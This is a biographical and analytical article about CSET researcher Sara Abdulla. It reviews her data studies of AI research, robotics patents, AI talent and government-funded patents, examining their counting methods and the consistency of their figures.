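# Sara Abdulla and her data analyses of AI research, patents and talent at Georgetown's CSET

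## Sara Abdulla's training, her post at CSET and the data she worked with

Sara M. Abdulla is a researcher who worked in the early 2020s as a data research analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation in Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service. Her reports there are based on counts of scientific papers, patents, university degrees and careers. Some compare countries in artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics. Others describe who does AI research in the United States, or which inventions came from government-funded research. CSET lists publications under her name from March 2021 to August 2023, and she has since moved on to doctoral and law study at Northwestern University.

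Most of the difficulty in counting AI papers and patents comes before the arithmetic, in deciding which databases to search, what makes a paper an AI paper, and whether four patent documents count as four inventions or one. Abdulla's colleagues at CSET had settled much of this before her first report came out, and her results depend partly on their choices.

### Education and earlier work

Abdulla earned a bachelor's degree in neuroscience, with a minor in philosophy, from Georgia State University in Atlanta, according to her CSET staff biography, *Sara Abdulla*. Before joining CSET, she helped track gut infections as a research assistant for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. She had also written about the ethics of neurotechnology in the criminal justice system and about far-right men's movements, though CSET gives no titles or dates for this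 work.

None of this is an obvious route to counting robot patents, though disease surveillance also involves turning scattered records into comparable numbers.

Abdulla calls herself a "CSET-Georgetown, Georgia Tech, and Georgia State Uni graduate" on her Bluesky profile. She gives no subject or degree for Georgia Tech, and CSET's biography of her doesn't mention it. Her wording leaves it unclear whether she took a degree there, since she also lists CSET, where she was an employee.

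### Her post at CSET

CSET was founded in 2019. In its annual report, CSET (2023) says its purpose is to give decision-makers data-driven analysis of the security implications of emerging technologies. It reports 63 full-time staff, up from two people at the start. Its data scientists, data research analysts, software engineers and translators work with specialists in particular countries or policy questions. Abdulla wrote several of her reports with such a specialist.

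Neither CSET nor Abdulla gives the dates of her employment, but her publications allow an estimate. *Mapping India's AI Potential* (Chahal, Abdulla and colleagues, 2021), the first report on her list, came out in March 2021 and used data as of January, so she had probably joined by the start of that year, possibly earlier. An author note from August 2021 calls her a data research analyst. *Bayh-Dole Patent Trends* (Abdulla and Corrigan, 2023), the last report on the list, describes her as a former analyst. Its latest revision is dated 24 August 2023, but its endnotes cite web pages consulted in January and March 2023, so she may have done much of the work while still on the staff.

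Abdulla helped make a tool now run by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), the CSET initiative that publishes free data tools on emerging technology, but there is no evidence that she held a post at the ETO. She is one of five people credited as authors on the Country Activity Tracker, a public tool for comparing countries that CSET released in August 2022. The ETO now presents it as one of its own tools in *introducing research almanac*. CSET lists Abdulla under "Alumni", "Analysis" and "Data Science". On CSET's *Our Team*, the entry for Adrian Thinnyun, another data research analyst, mentions that he supports the ETO, but Abdulla's biography has no such line.

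### The merged corpus of papers

No single database holds all the world's research. Commercial indexes such as Web of Science cover selected journals. The preprint server arXiv holds papers that authors post, often before a journal accepts them, and China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI) holds much Chinese work that Western indexes miss. CSET therefore bought or downloaded several of these databases and combined them into what it calls its merged corpus.

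For the India report, Chahal and colleagues used a version that drew on Web of Science, CNKI, Dimensions, Microsoft Academic Graph and arXiv. It held 109.8 million unique papers from 2010 to 2019, in Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese, Portuguese, Spanish and other languages. They estimated that this was over 90 percent of the world's scholarly output in that period.

To count only "unique" papers, CSET has to find duplicate records and combine their details, such as authors' affiliations, citations and abstracts, into one entry. If a team posts a paper on arXiv and presents it at a conference that Web of Science indexes, and the paper also appears in Dimensions, the raw files contain three records of it. Any duplicate that CSET misses adds a paper to some country's total. If it misses duplicates more often for one country, perhaps because that country's papers carry titles in two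 languages, the ranking shifts too. CSET was still working on this towards the end of Abdulla's time there. *Our roadmap for the Map of Science and Merged Academic Corpus*, which ETO published in the autumn of 2022, includes better de-duplication among the planned improvements.

The contents of the corpus have also changed. In October 2021, *New Interactive Resource* (Price, 2021) reproduced a CSET announcement that put the corpus at more than 260 million documents from six sources. The sixth was Papers with Code, a site that links papers to software. At the end of its third year, CSET gave a figure of about 240 million. ETO's *Documentation* of the corpus now lists over 280 million articles from five platforms. The sources today include The Lens, OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar and arXiv, according to ETO's *Documentation* of its newer cluster dataset.

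Abdulla's comparisons are harder to check now that CNKI is no longer on that list. ETO's *Documentation* of its Map of Science warns that the sources lack papers available only in China-based journals, and advises caution with figures on Chinese organisations and authors. A count for 2010 to 2019 run today would use different data from hers, which could by itself explain a lower Chinese total.

### Deciding which papers are about AI

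To identify AI papers, CSET trained a classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort items into categories. Searching for the words "artificial intelligence" would miss most AI papers, because their authors tend to write about a particular technique, and would catch many that mention AI in passing. A list of keywords does better, but someone has to choose the words and the list goes out of date quickly. James Dunham, Jennifer Melot and Dewey Murdick described the classifier in *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text* (2020), which Abdulla cites for her own counts of robotics research.

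The examples came from arXiv, where authors tag their papers with subjects such as computer vision, robotics or machine learning, chosen from a list that the site's editors maintain. Dunham, Melot and Murdick treated these tags as the correct answers and trained a model to predict them from a paper's text and other details. They then applied the model to papers in the larger databases, which lack these tags. In effect, an AI paper is one that resembles the papers whose authors chose an AI-related tag on arXiv. CSET therefore doesn't have to argue over the definition of AI, and the definition changes with the field. But the category also depends on who uses arXiv and how they tag their papers, and an engineer who applies a standard neural network to crop disease may never post there.

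For a single model covering seven AI-related subjects, the three report a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.85. Precision is the share of the papers the model picks out that belong to the category, and recall is the share of the papers in the category that the model finds. If the model labels 10,000 of a country's papers as AI, about 8,300 of those labels are right and 1,700 are wrong. The 8,300 are 85 percent of the country's AI papers, so the country has about 9,765 (8,300 divided by 0.85) and the model has missed about 1,465. The two errors nearly cancel, so the total of 10,000 is only about 2 percent too high.

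That is reassuring for national totals but much less so for a list of individual papers, where one entry in six may be wrong. The cancelling also assumes that the error rates on arXiv hold elsewhere and are similar across countries, and this assumption is the weak point in a comparison between, say, the United States and China. The authors report F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) between 0.75 and 0.86 for the narrower subjects of language processing, computer vision and robotics.

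The robotics paper counts in *China's Robotics Patent Landscape* (Abdulla, 2021), her first report as sole author, also include only work in English, so they omit research that Chinese engineers published in Chinese. Abdulla attributed a paper to a country if at least one author had an affiliation there, so a paper with authors in Beijing and Boston counts for both China and the United States.

CSET still uses the approach. It publishes research metadata that supplement OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarship. The release by CSET (2025) still refers to the 2020 paper, and the May release by CSET (2026) again includes the output of CSET's own classifiers.

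### The Map of Science

CSET groups the papers in the merged corpus by their connections to find research topics that have no name yet, because a classifier can only find categories that somebody has already named. ETO's *Documentation* of the Research Cluster Dataset defines a cluster as a group of articles that cite each other unusually often and have similar text in their titles and abstracts. The dataset has nearly 92,000 clusters. The Map of Science, a public tool, displays them with their usual subjects, growth and links to neighbouring clusters.

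An analyst can combine the two methods by measuring what share of a cluster's papers the classifier labels as AI, then checking which countries' authors contribute most to the cluster or how quickly it is growing. A hospital imaging cluster may turn out to be mostly AI even though its papers appear in medical journals.

CSET explained such uses in its data snapshots, short web articles that each show how one dataset can be used. Abdulla's staff page lists five snapshots from the series on the Map of Science, published between August 2021 and February 2022. Three more belong to a series on PARAT, CSET's tracker of AI research, patenting and hiring by private companies. They include the opening article, *Exploring CSET's PARAT* (February 2022), and *Examining Patent Data in PARAT* (March 2022). A paper's authors usually state where they work, so research can be assigned to a company as well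 as to a country, and a patent names its owner.

### Counting patents by family

Patents need different treatment because one invention generates many documents. An inventor files an application, may amend it, and receives a patent if the office approves. A patent applies only in the country or region that granted it, so an inventor who wants protection elsewhere files again in each place. Counting every document would therefore inflate the totals of inventors who file the most.

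Abdulla counts patent families. A family comprises all the documents for one invention, linked by a shared "priority document", the original application. In her robotics reports, she counts a family only if it includes at least one granted patent. She assigns each family to the country of its first application. CSET researchers had compared this rule with two alternatives, the country of the owner and the country of the first inventor, and found a high level of agreement. She dates each family by the year of its latest publication. She leaves out utility models, a cheaper and less strictly examined form of patent offered by China, Japan, Germany and other countries.

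Take an invented case, a robotic gripper with four documents:

1. a US application, published in 2015, which is the priority document;
2. a US patent, granted in 2016;
3. a second US patent, granted in 2018, on a follow-up application of the kind that patent lawyers call a continuation;
4. a Japanese patent, granted in 2019.

The gripper has four patent documents, three American and one Japanese. Under the robotics report's rules, they count as one American patent from 2019. It also counts as an invention protected outside its home country, which Abdulla uses as a rough sign of quality. Abdulla and Corrigan, who study patents from US government-funded research, count only the first granted US patent in each family and date it by its grant. If federal money had helped pay for the gripper, they would also count it once, but in 2016.

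If no office had granted a patent on the gripper, both counts would exclude it. The India report would still include it, because Chahal and colleagues group both applications and grants into families. So the patent figures in her reports are not interchangeable, even when they all count families. Comparing levels or years between two reports requires checking each report's counting rules first.

An outside firm, 1790 Analytics, largely decided which patents concern AI or robotics, combining keywords with the classification codes that patent offices attach to every document. Its category definitions are proprietary, so outsiders cannot fully reproduce the selection.

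### Her publications at CSET

Abdulla's staff page at CSET lists works under "Related Content" without naming their authors. The list includes a notice that the broadcaster CNBC had cited a CSET snapshot, so being listed does not prove that she wrote a work. Four works name her in their by-lines, and a later CSET citation credits her for a fifth, the Country Activity Tracker. *Trends in Robotics Patents* (Konaev and Abdulla, 2021) is dated October on its cover and November on the staff page.

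The listed work closest to her earlier job in public health is about biosafety level-3 laboratories, which handle dangerous pathogens under strict containment. CSET introduces it by explaining that these laboratories are used to develop vaccines and therapies and to study how pathogens interact with their hosts, work that may help prevent pandemics.

In the table, a dash means that the entry comes from CSET's list, which names no authors.

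| Date | Work | Subject | Co-authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | *Mapping India's AI Potential* | India's AI talent, research, patents, investment and computing | Husanjot Chahal, Jonathan Murdick, Ilya Rahkovsky |
| August 2021 | *China's Robotics Patent Landscape* | Chinese robotics patents and their quality | None |
| October 2021 | *Trends in Robotics Patents* | Robotics patents worldwide and in Russia | Margarita Konaev |
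| 2021–2022 | Five data snapshots | The Map of Science | – |
| From February 2022 | Three data snapshots | PARAT | – |
| May 2022 | *Quad AI* | AI in the United States, Australia, Japan and India | – |
| August 2022 | *Country Activity Tracker* | Tool comparing countries' AI activity | Husanjot Chahal, Jennifer Melot, Zachary Arnold, Ilya Rahkovsky |
| August–November 2022 | Work on biosafety level-3 laboratories | Research infrastructure for pathogens | – |
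| November 2022 | *China's AI Workforce* | AI workers in China | – |
| 2022–2023 | Five data snapshots | US Department of Education data | – |
| May 2023 | *Financing "The New Oil"* | Investment in Israeli AI companies | – |
| May–July 2023 | Report on cybersecurity education | Preparing workers for US cybersecurity jobs | – |
| July 2023 | *Voices of Innovation* | Influential AI researchers in the United States | – |
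| August 2023 | *Bayh-Dole Patent Trends* | US patents from government-funded research | Jack Corrigan |

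## Comparing countries' AI and robotics, 2021 to 2022

### India's five indicators

Chahal and colleagues assessed India's prospects in AI with five indicators: engineering and computer science graduates, research papers, patents, private companies and investment in them, and cloud computing (computing power that customers rent over the internet). They left out data, which such lists usually include because AI systems learn from it. They argued that each AI task needs its own data and that a rough substitute such as population size could mislead. For example, a hospital needs labelled scans to train a diagnostic program, and having a billion phone users in the country does not provide them.

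India did best on the number of AI papers. Researchers there contributed to 84,384 from 2010 to 2019, which put the country fourth, closely behind the United Kingdom, but it ranked 15th by citations. Only 16 percent of the Indian papers had a co-author abroad, the lowest share among the ten largest producers, and Chahal and colleagues thought this isolation held down the quality of the work. Causation could also run the other way, since researchers whose work attracts little notice will find fewer foreign partners.

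India's education system was weak at the doctoral level. In 2016–17 it produced 31 engineering master's graduates for every doctoral graduate, compared with about six in the United States. Only 2.5 percent of Indian higher education institutions ran doctoral programmes, and many students left the country. About 783 Indians a year earned engineering doctorates in the United States, equal to 21 percent of the number who earned them in India. These figures cover all of engineering because China does not publish separate numbers for computer science, so they count graduates in fields such as civil engineering as AI talent.

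Chahal and colleagues found 361 privately owned AI companies in India. Investment in them nearly tripled in 2019, mostly because of a few large takeovers. India ranked eighth in AI patents. It was weakest in computing, spending $2.5 billion on public cloud services in 2018, 2.4 percent of the American figure. The team had less confidence in the cloud numbers, which came from industry reports that gave little explanation of their methods.

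### China's lead in robotics patents

For her brief on China, Abdulla used patents as the main measure and checked it against papers and robot sales. Robotics patents were growing faster worldwide than patents in general, and China's were growing fastest among the large producers. She gives two dates for China's rise: 2009, when it passed the United States, and 2015, when it became the world leader. Passing the United States did not put China first, because Japan and South Korea were also ahead of the United States in Konaev and Abdulla's totals for 2005 to 2019.

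According to the brief, China led the world in patent applications of all kinds from 2011 and in patents granted from 2019. Abdulla's list of the top five robotics patenters for 2010 to 2019 also begins with the United States, followed by China, Japan, South Korea and Germany. That order cannot be a ranking if China had been ahead of the United States since 2009.

Of the 100 organisations with the most robotics patents, 54 were Chinese, 15 Japanese, 10 South Korean and 9 German. No more than 9 were American, although the United States had far more patents than Germany, so its patents must be spread over many more owners. Countries where a few large institutions file most of the patents are overrepresented in such a list.

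Abdulla sorted the 25 largest robotics patent filers in each leading country into companies, universities, government-funded institutes and others. Companies dominated in most countries, but the great majority of China's top filers were universities and very few were companies. South Korea had the second-most universities among its top filers, though far fewer than China. The Chinese universities with the most robotics patents also published the most robotics papers, which led her to suggest that they treat patents as another form of academic output.

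She also suggested that the universities might hold patents through companies of their own, or work with large firms that use the inventions. She warned that apparently harmless collaboration with Chinese universities could feed research into China's emerging industries. Her data show who owns the patents but not who uses them, so they cannot be used to test that warning.

### Three tests of patent quality

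Critics had questioned whether so many patents in so few years could all be valuable. Abdulla looked at three indicators of quality, which she said were crude and could not determine the value of any single patent.

Filing for patent protection in other countries costs money, so it suggests that an inventor expects to sell there. Only about 5 percent of robotics patents from China had been published outside the country, compared with about half of those from the United States and Japan and over a quarter of those from Taiwan.

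Counting only patents published abroad can erase a country's lead. In a hypothetical case, inventors in one country receive 10,000 robotics patents and publish 5 percent of them abroad, while inventors in another receive 1,000 and publish half of them abroad. The first country leads ten to one in patents granted, but each country has 500 patents published abroad.

The order reverses with the real totals. Konaev and Abdulla counted 25,154 Chinese robotics patents for 2005 to 2019, and 5 percent of them is about 1,260. Half of the 9,554 American patents is about 4,800, and half of Japan's 15,130 is about 7,600.

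Abdulla's reply is that the Chinese market is enormous. China has been the world's largest market for industrial robots since 2013, and an inventor who plans to sell only there has little reason to pay for a patent in Germany. This is a fair but partial answer, because the United States also has a large home market and its inventors still published about half of their robotics patents abroad. Chinese inventors also had a financial reason to file abroad. Shanghai offered RMB 30,000 for an international patent, many times its flat payment for a domestic one, but few robotics inventors took up the offer. Still, the 5 percent should not be read as the share of patents that are good, because it is a better guide to where inventors expect to sell than to how well their robots work.

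An inventor in China can apply for both an invention patent and a utility model, which costs less, on the same idea, but the patent office will grant only one. An analysis for Bloomberg found that owners had abandoned most of the Chinese utility models granted in 2013 within five years. Abdulla left utility models out of her main counts, so China's lead does not depend on them, but she used them to compare filers. She reasoned that an organisation with mostly invention patents is more serious about protecting its work. Most of the Chinese organisations had a much lower proportion of invention patents than the top filers elsewhere.

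There were exceptions, some with military connections. The list of China's most prolific robotics patenters included four of the "Seven Sons of National Defense", universities with historical ties to the Chinese military, and two other universities that were among the ten supplying the most graduates to major defence companies. Most of these universities had high proportions of invention patents, as did Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer and one of the few companies on the list.

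The remaining test concerned the reimbursements that regional governments in China paid inventors for filing patents. Beijing reportedly paid RMB 1,500 for a patent, and Shanghai up to RMB 2,000 plus 80 percent of the filing cost for a granted invention patent. A filer could therefore profit from a patent with no commercial value. Beijing capped the total at RMB 1 million a year for each filer, so the scheme mattered less to very large companies than to small ones.

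Abdulla drew here on a 2014 study of Chinese university patents filed from 2000 to 2009, by Christian Fisch, Joern Block and Philipp Sandner. Both reimbursement and extra research funding for top universities appeared to increase the number of applications. The research funding also appeared to improve patent quality, measured by how often later patents cited a patent in its first five years. Reimbursement did not significantly improve quality. Most of the boom in Chinese robotics patents came after 2014, years after the patents in the study were filed.

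China announced in January 2021 that it would end most of these subsidies, with a partial exception for international patents until June 2025. Companies with enough patents could still pay less corporate tax, and companies still needed patents to list on the Shanghai exchange's technology board. Abdulla left open whether patent grants would fall or improve once the payments stopped, since her data ended in 2019.

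Figures in the later report also cast some doubt on her suspicion that Chinese examiners set a lower standard. Konaev and Abdulla note that the patent offices of China, the United States and India each granted less than 43 percent of applications in 2019, while those of Japan, South Korea and Russia granted around 75 percent. China's low grant rate does not support the idea that it approves nearly everything, but it does not prove strict examination either, because an office that receives many poor applications should reject many.

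### China's robots since the brief

Abdulla thought that commercial production might lag behind research and patenting. When she wrote, Japan was the largest manufacturer of robots, and Chinese suppliers had provided about 29 percent of the robots installed in China in 2019. In 2025 they supplied 55 percent, or 195,000 of 354,000, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). China accounted for 59 percent of robot installations worldwide that year.

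The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry body whose earlier data Abdulla used, has since published newer figures. China had 2,027,000 robots working in factories in 2024, according to IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025), and Chinese makers outsold foreign ones there for the first time that year. The world total reached 5 million in 2025, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. In China that year, installations by foreign suppliers grew by 27 percent and those by domestic suppliers by 15 percent, so the domestic share fell slightly.

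The growth fits Abdulla's idea of a lag, but sales figures cannot show that the university patents led to the robots. The robots could have gained much of the market without those patents because of their low prices, which she also mentioned.

### Robotics worldwide and in Russia

Konaev and Abdulla extended the comparison to robotics patents from 88 countries between 2005 and 2019, a total of 72,618.

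| Country | Patents, 2005–2019 | Share of world total | Patents, 2019 | Share of world total, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 25,154 | 34.6% | 5,430 | 43.3% |
| Japan | 15,130 | 20.8% | 1,903 | 15.2% |
| South Korea | 11,144 | 15.4% | 1,215 | 9.7% |
| United States | 9,554 | 13.2% | 2,155 | 17.2% |
| Germany | 3,439 | 4.7% | 566 | 4.5% |
| Russia | 1,701 | 2.3% | 217 | 1.7% |

The United States came fourth over the whole period but second in 2019. It led in medical, aerospace, military and telepresence robots, and in robots with AI features, while China led in industrial, agricultural and underwater robots, among others. Only 1,116 of the patents, 1.5 percent, had AI features, so a country's rank in this table is weak evidence about its AI.

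Russia was sixth overall but third in military robotics, where it had 17 percent of the world's patents. Konaev and Abdulla connect this with the Russian military's plans to reduce its casualties and modernise its equipment. One of the main patent recipients was the Degtyarev Plant, a weapons manufacturer that has worked on an armed ground robot called Nerekhta.

The 17 percent is a share of a very small total. Russia had 76 of the world's 446 military robotics patents over fifteen years, about five a year. The ranking also partly reflects how willing each country is to publish, because a patent makes an invention public and many governments restrict what their military suppliers may disclose. Konaev and Abdulla suspect that patents understate Russia's work, since its defence engineers are more reluctant to file than American ones. Russia was far behind in civilian industry, with six robots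 for every 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2019, compared with a world average of 113.

### Partners and investors: the Quad and Israel

The next two studies looked at ties between countries. Abdulla wrote *Quad AI* (May 2022) with Chahal, Ngor Luong and Konaev, according to CSET's *Tag Archive*. The Quad is a semi-formal group of the United States, Australia, India and Japan, and technology is a large part of its agenda. According to the paper's executive summary, the four countries together produced nearly 650,000 AI papers from 2010 to 2020.

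They found that the group worked as three separate partnerships with the United States. American researchers co-wrote at least 19 percent of each other member's internationally co-authored AI papers. The equivalent rate between any two of Australia, India and Japan never exceeded 4 percent. Each of the three worked more with China than with either of the others, and investment followed the same pattern. Some of this is because China produces so many AI papers that almost any country will have more joint papers with it than with Australia, even with no preference for Chinese partners.

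The summary also places all four countries in the world's top ten for AI research by citations, although the India report had ranked India 15th fourteen months earlier. One more year of papers could hardly explain the difference, so the two studies probably measured citations differently.

The technology news site The Register took up the finding on weak ties in *Quad nations pledge deeper collaboration on infosec data sharing and more*, writing that CSET had questioned whether the Quad could succeed and had found "systemic problems". That is harsher than the authors' conclusion that success depends largely on closer ties among the three Indo-Pacific members.

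Abdulla wrote *Financing "The New Oil"*, a 2023 CSET report on Israel, with Anthony Ferrara, a US Air Force major on a fellowship at CSET. They wanted to know whether Chinese investors were gaining access to technology that American money had helped develop, and used Crunchbase, a commercial database of companies and deals, to study investment from 2010 to 2021. They counted 1,323 private AI companies in Israel, twice as many as in the rest of the Middle East combined.

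Ferrara and Abdulla found little Chinese investment. Chinese investors took part in 3.4 percent of deals, never more than ten a year, and their activity had declined since 2019. American investors took part in 30 percent of deals, which brought in 61 percent of the disclosed capital. Ferrara and Abdulla were still concerned because six of the ten companies with the largest Chinese investments worked on autonomous vehicles, synthetic vision, robotics or edge computing, which could have military uses.

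Crunchbase rarely shows how much each investor put in, so CSET credits the full value of a deal to every country involved. The report also gives a total of 1,031 deals, 476 of them involving Americans, which would make the American share 46 percent rather than 30. The lower figure probably comes from counting a deal once for each investor country. Intel's $15.3 billion purchase of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, in 2017 accounts for about 60 percent of the $25.6 billion in capital that Israeli AI companies disclosed over the whole period.

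### The Country Activity Tracker

The August 2022 Country Activity Tracker let readers make such comparisons themselves. ETO lists Abdulla among the contributors to the tracker's concept, design and analysis, and documentation. The tracker covers three of the five indicators in the India report (research, patents and private investment) but not the other two, talent and computing.

CSET's *Country Activity Tracker* page describes three uses: examining one country's AI activity, comparing it with others, and looking for possible collaboration. A user first chooses research, patents or investment, then the countries, then a branch of AI. As examples, ETO's *Keeping up with AI around the world* compares American, Chinese, French and Japanese papers on computer vision, shows which countries' researchers work most often with those in Southeast Asia, and ranks that region's AI companies by venture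 capital. Users can also treat a group such as NATO or the European Union as a single unit.

When the team was preparing CSET's *Country Activity Tracker (CAT)* in November 2021, it had research data for 217 countries and territories, patents from 52 offices and AI companies in 130 countries, according to the tracker's methods page. A company could qualify through its business description, a Crunchbase label, or a single AI paper or patent recorded in PARAT. These criteria are broad, so the tracker's company counts aren't comparable with the 361 in the India report.

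The patent figures show where inventors file, which may differ from where they live. About half of the applications in the United States come from abroad. ETO uses the country of first filing as a proxy for the inventor's country, as in Abdulla's robotics reports. The investment figures exclude publicly traded companies, so they omit AI spending by the largest American technology firms.

ETO last made a major update to the data in October 2025. Readers can use the data to check whether India still ranks fourth in AI papers, if they allow for the change in the underlying databases since 2021.

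## AI talent and government-funded patents, 2022 to 2023

Most of Abdulla's remaining work at CSET was about talent, on which the Country Activity Tracker has no figures. She worked on studies of job advertisements in China, degrees in the United States and the careers of leading American AI researchers, which CSET published between November 2022 and July 2023. In her last CSET report, she returned to patents, looking at those funded by the US government.

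### Job advertisements in China

China publishes few statistics on who works in AI, so *China's AI Workforce* (Gehlhaus, Boisson and colleagues, 2022) looks at whom employers were trying to hire. It uses 6.8 million job postings that AMPLYFI, a British machine-learning company, had collected from four Chinese job boards. Abdulla is the third of six authors, and they do not specify who did what.

More than 30 percent of the postings counted as AI or AI-related, and 955,000, or 14 percent of the total, were for technical jobs. The definition is broad, covering any occupation whose members could work on AI with a little extra training, such as network administrators. The team searched the technical postings for terms such as "machine learning" and "robotics" and found at least one in about 58,000 of them, or 6 percent of the technical postings and less than 1 percent of the whole sample. The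 58,000 figure is a better measure of how many jobs involved AI, and Gehlhaus and colleagues acknowledge that the broad count overstates the number.

Employers wanted a master's degree or doctorate for 17 percent of the computing jobs that mentioned AI, compared with 4 percent of all computing jobs. Most AI-related postings were for junior staff. The team suspected that companies find senior people through personal contacts, universities and internal referrals. If so, job boards are a poor guide to the competition for top researchers. The job site 51Job supplied 95 percent of the postings, and the team avoided nearly all comparisons with the United States.

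Three CSET researchers continued the work without Abdulla. *Assessing China's AI Workforce* (Peterson, Luong and Feldgoise, 2023) found that more than three-quarters of AI job postings from spring 2021 were in the Yangtze River Delta, the Pearl River Delta and the area around Beijing.

### Degrees in the United States

By 2022, 440 Chinese universities offered an undergraduate major in AI, according to Gehlhaus and colleagues. Only five American institutions did in 2021, though the country now has at least 74 AI majors, according to The Star's *Can a major in AI help students in a shaky job market?* (2026). Analysts counting American AI graduates in the 2010s therefore had to use degrees in other subjects.

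CSET published a series of five data snapshots using the Department of Education's national database of degrees. It classified computer science, bioinformatics, computer and electrical engineering, nanotechnology, cybersecurity and some newer data science majors as "AI-related". All five snapshots are on Abdulla's staff page. CSET credits the first, *Leading the Charge*, to her in a note to a later snapshot, *A Byte Out of the Gap*.

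Abdulla found that the number of AI-related bachelor's and master's degrees had each risen by about 120 percent since 2011, and the number of doctorates by 33 percent. She also says AI-related degrees grew by about 5 percent a year. At that rate, they would rise by only 63 percent over ten years, and a 120 percent rise over the same period would require about 8 percent a year. Three of the ten universities that awarded the most AI-related bachelor's degrees taught entirely online, while elite universities awarded many of the doctorates.

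CNBC cited a snapshot by Abdulla in a March 2024 article on whether AI degrees are worth their cost, according to CSET's *Colleges are touting AI degree programs* (2024). CSET describes the 120 percent as growth in "AI degree programs" in its summary of the article, but such programmes hardly existed in the United States during the decade Abdulla studied. Her figure mainly measures growth in computer science and engineering.

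The other snapshots break the degrees down further. CSET's *The Glass Classroom* compares men with women, and *A Byte Out of the Gap* covers students who identified as Black in the government data.

| AI-related degree | Growth, 2011–2021 | Men's degrees for each woman's, start and end of decade | Black students' share, 2011 and 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | About 120% | 5, then 4 | 9%, then 7.5% |
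| Master's | About 120% | 3, then 2 | About 5% in both years |
| Doctorate | 33% | 4, then just over 3 | 2%, then 3% |

The ratio of men to women earning AI-related bachelor's degrees fell from five to one in 2011 to four to one in 2021, but the gap in numbers grew from 44,716 to 84,064. These figures imply that women's degrees rose from roughly 11,000 to 28,000 a year and men's from roughly 56,000 to 112,000. Women's degrees grew faster in percentage terms, but from such a low base that the increase for men was still about three times as large.

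The rise in Black students' share of doctorates is based on small numbers, 76 doctorates in 2011 and 159 in 2021. CSET's *Expanding the Reach* shows that historically Black colleges awarded about 21 percent of Black students' AI-related bachelor's degrees in 2011 and 15 percent in 2021. The number they awarded rose, but the number awarded by other institutions rose faster. Below the bachelor's level, AI-related awards grew by nearly 15 percent over the decade, according to CSET's *The Dynamic Face of AI Pre-Baccalaureate Credentials*. Certificates requiring less than a year of study more than doubled, while two-year associate degrees fell by 19 percent.

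### Cybersecurity colleges

In *Building the Cybersecurity Workforce Pipeline*, Koslosky, Crawford and Abdulla (2023) used the same federal database to test whether the 365 colleges designated as National Centers of Academic Excellence in Cybersecurity produced more cybersecurity graduates than other colleges. The National Security Agency runs this programme, which designates colleges whose courses meet federal standards.

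They found that the designated colleges made up 9 percent of institutions but awarded 50 percent of bachelor's degrees in cybersecurity and related fields in 2020, up from 37 percent in 2010. Because these colleges are large and awarded 40 percent of bachelor's degrees in all subjects, the fairer comparison is between 40 and 50 percent. A bachelor's degree from a designated college was therefore about one and a half times as likely to be in a cyber field as one from elsewhere.

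Koslosky and colleagues could not tell whether the designation caused the difference, because colleges that were already strong in the subject may have been the ones that applied. The count also includes students who graduated before their college joined. Western Governors University, for example, received its designation in 2020, but the count includes its roughly 13,000 cyber graduates from the whole decade. The authors still recommended that Congress formally authorise the programme and fund it every year, which is a stronger conclusion than their comparison supports. CSET repeated the finding in *Identifying Cyber Education Hotspots*, giving the 40 percent figure alongside the 50 percent one. The programme had 445 members by then.

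### Who leads American AI research

*Voices of Innovation*, which CSET published in July 2023, is about individual researchers. Abdulla wrote it with Husanjot Chahal, her co-author on India and the Quad. Its author note lists her as a former analyst, but the June cybersecurity report still lists her as staff, so she probably left CSET around mid-2023.

There is no agreed definition of a leading researcher. Abdulla and Chahal took the 460,609 AI papers in CSET's merged corpus that had an author at a US institution and appeared between 2010 and 2021. From these they made three lists of 100 people:

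- those with the most papers;
- those whose papers had the most citations;
- those with the highest h-index.

The h-index is the largest number h such that a researcher has h papers cited at least h times each. A researcher whose six papers have 50, 18, 7, 5, 4 and 1 citations has an h-index of 4, because only four of the papers have at least five citations. The h-index would still be 4 if the most-cited paper had 5,000 citations, so a researcher needs many well-cited papers to have a high h-index.

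The other two measures are easier to distort. The researcher with the most papers averaged 75 a year, about one every five days, and Abdulla and Chahal note doubts about whether anyone can contribute meaningfully to so many. When researchers are ranked by citations, a student who helped with the early stages of one famous company paper can appear as a leading researcher, and Abdulla and Chahal found a handful of such cases.

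The three measures produce lists of leaders that overlap less than one might expect. The lists have 300 places but only 217 people on them, so 83 places went to people who already had one. Somebody on two lists accounts for one of those 83, and somebody on all three accounts for two, so between 42 and 83 people were on more than one list. At least 134 of the 217, over 60 percent, were on only one.

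The choice also affects where the leaders appear to work. About 74 percent of the whole group worked mainly at universities while they published, but 61 of the 100 most-cited researchers worked in industry. Google employed the most people (38), followed by the University of California (21) and Stanford (17). Ten institutions accounted for 62 percent of the group.

Of the 217 researchers, 203 were men and 14 were women. Most were late in their careers or had retired. The method probably exaggerates this pattern because it relies on citations, which tend to favor older men at famous universities even if others do equally good work. Citations take years to build up, and Abdulla and Chahal concede that well-connected researchers tend to cite each other and overlook newcomers and people at less-known institutions. They also cite a study that found a citation advantage for men and for researchers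 at elite institutions. Limiting the count to papers from 2010 onwards removes some of the advantage of age, but a professor who already ran a large laboratory in 2010 still had a head start.

### Where they came from and whether they stayed

Abdulla and Chahal searched CVs, LinkedIn profiles, Wikipedia and other public sources for each person's background. They found that at least 152 of the 217, or 70 percent, were born or educated outside the United States. The most common places of origin were China (50 researchers), India (14), the United Kingdom (10) and Taiwan (9).

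CSET wrote in its web summary of the report that nearly 70 percent "were born abroad", but Abdulla and Chahal measured where people had studied. An American with one degree from Oxford would count as educated abroad. The error may be small, because all but a few of the 152 had at least an undergraduate degree from another country, according to an endnote, and most people take their first degree where they grew up. The researchers also left out anyone whose background was unclear, so they may have missed some immigrants. The 70 percent is a reasonable estimate of the share born abroad.

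About 87 percent of the foreign-born or foreign-educated group still had a US affiliation in September 2022. This includes people who also held a post in another country. For those who worked only for US institutions, the text gives a range of 77 to 84 percent, which does not match the figures for the separate lists:

| List | Born or educated abroad | Of these, still working only for US institutions |
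|---|---|---|
| Most papers | 71 | 60 (85%) |
| Most citations | 69 | 54 (78%) |
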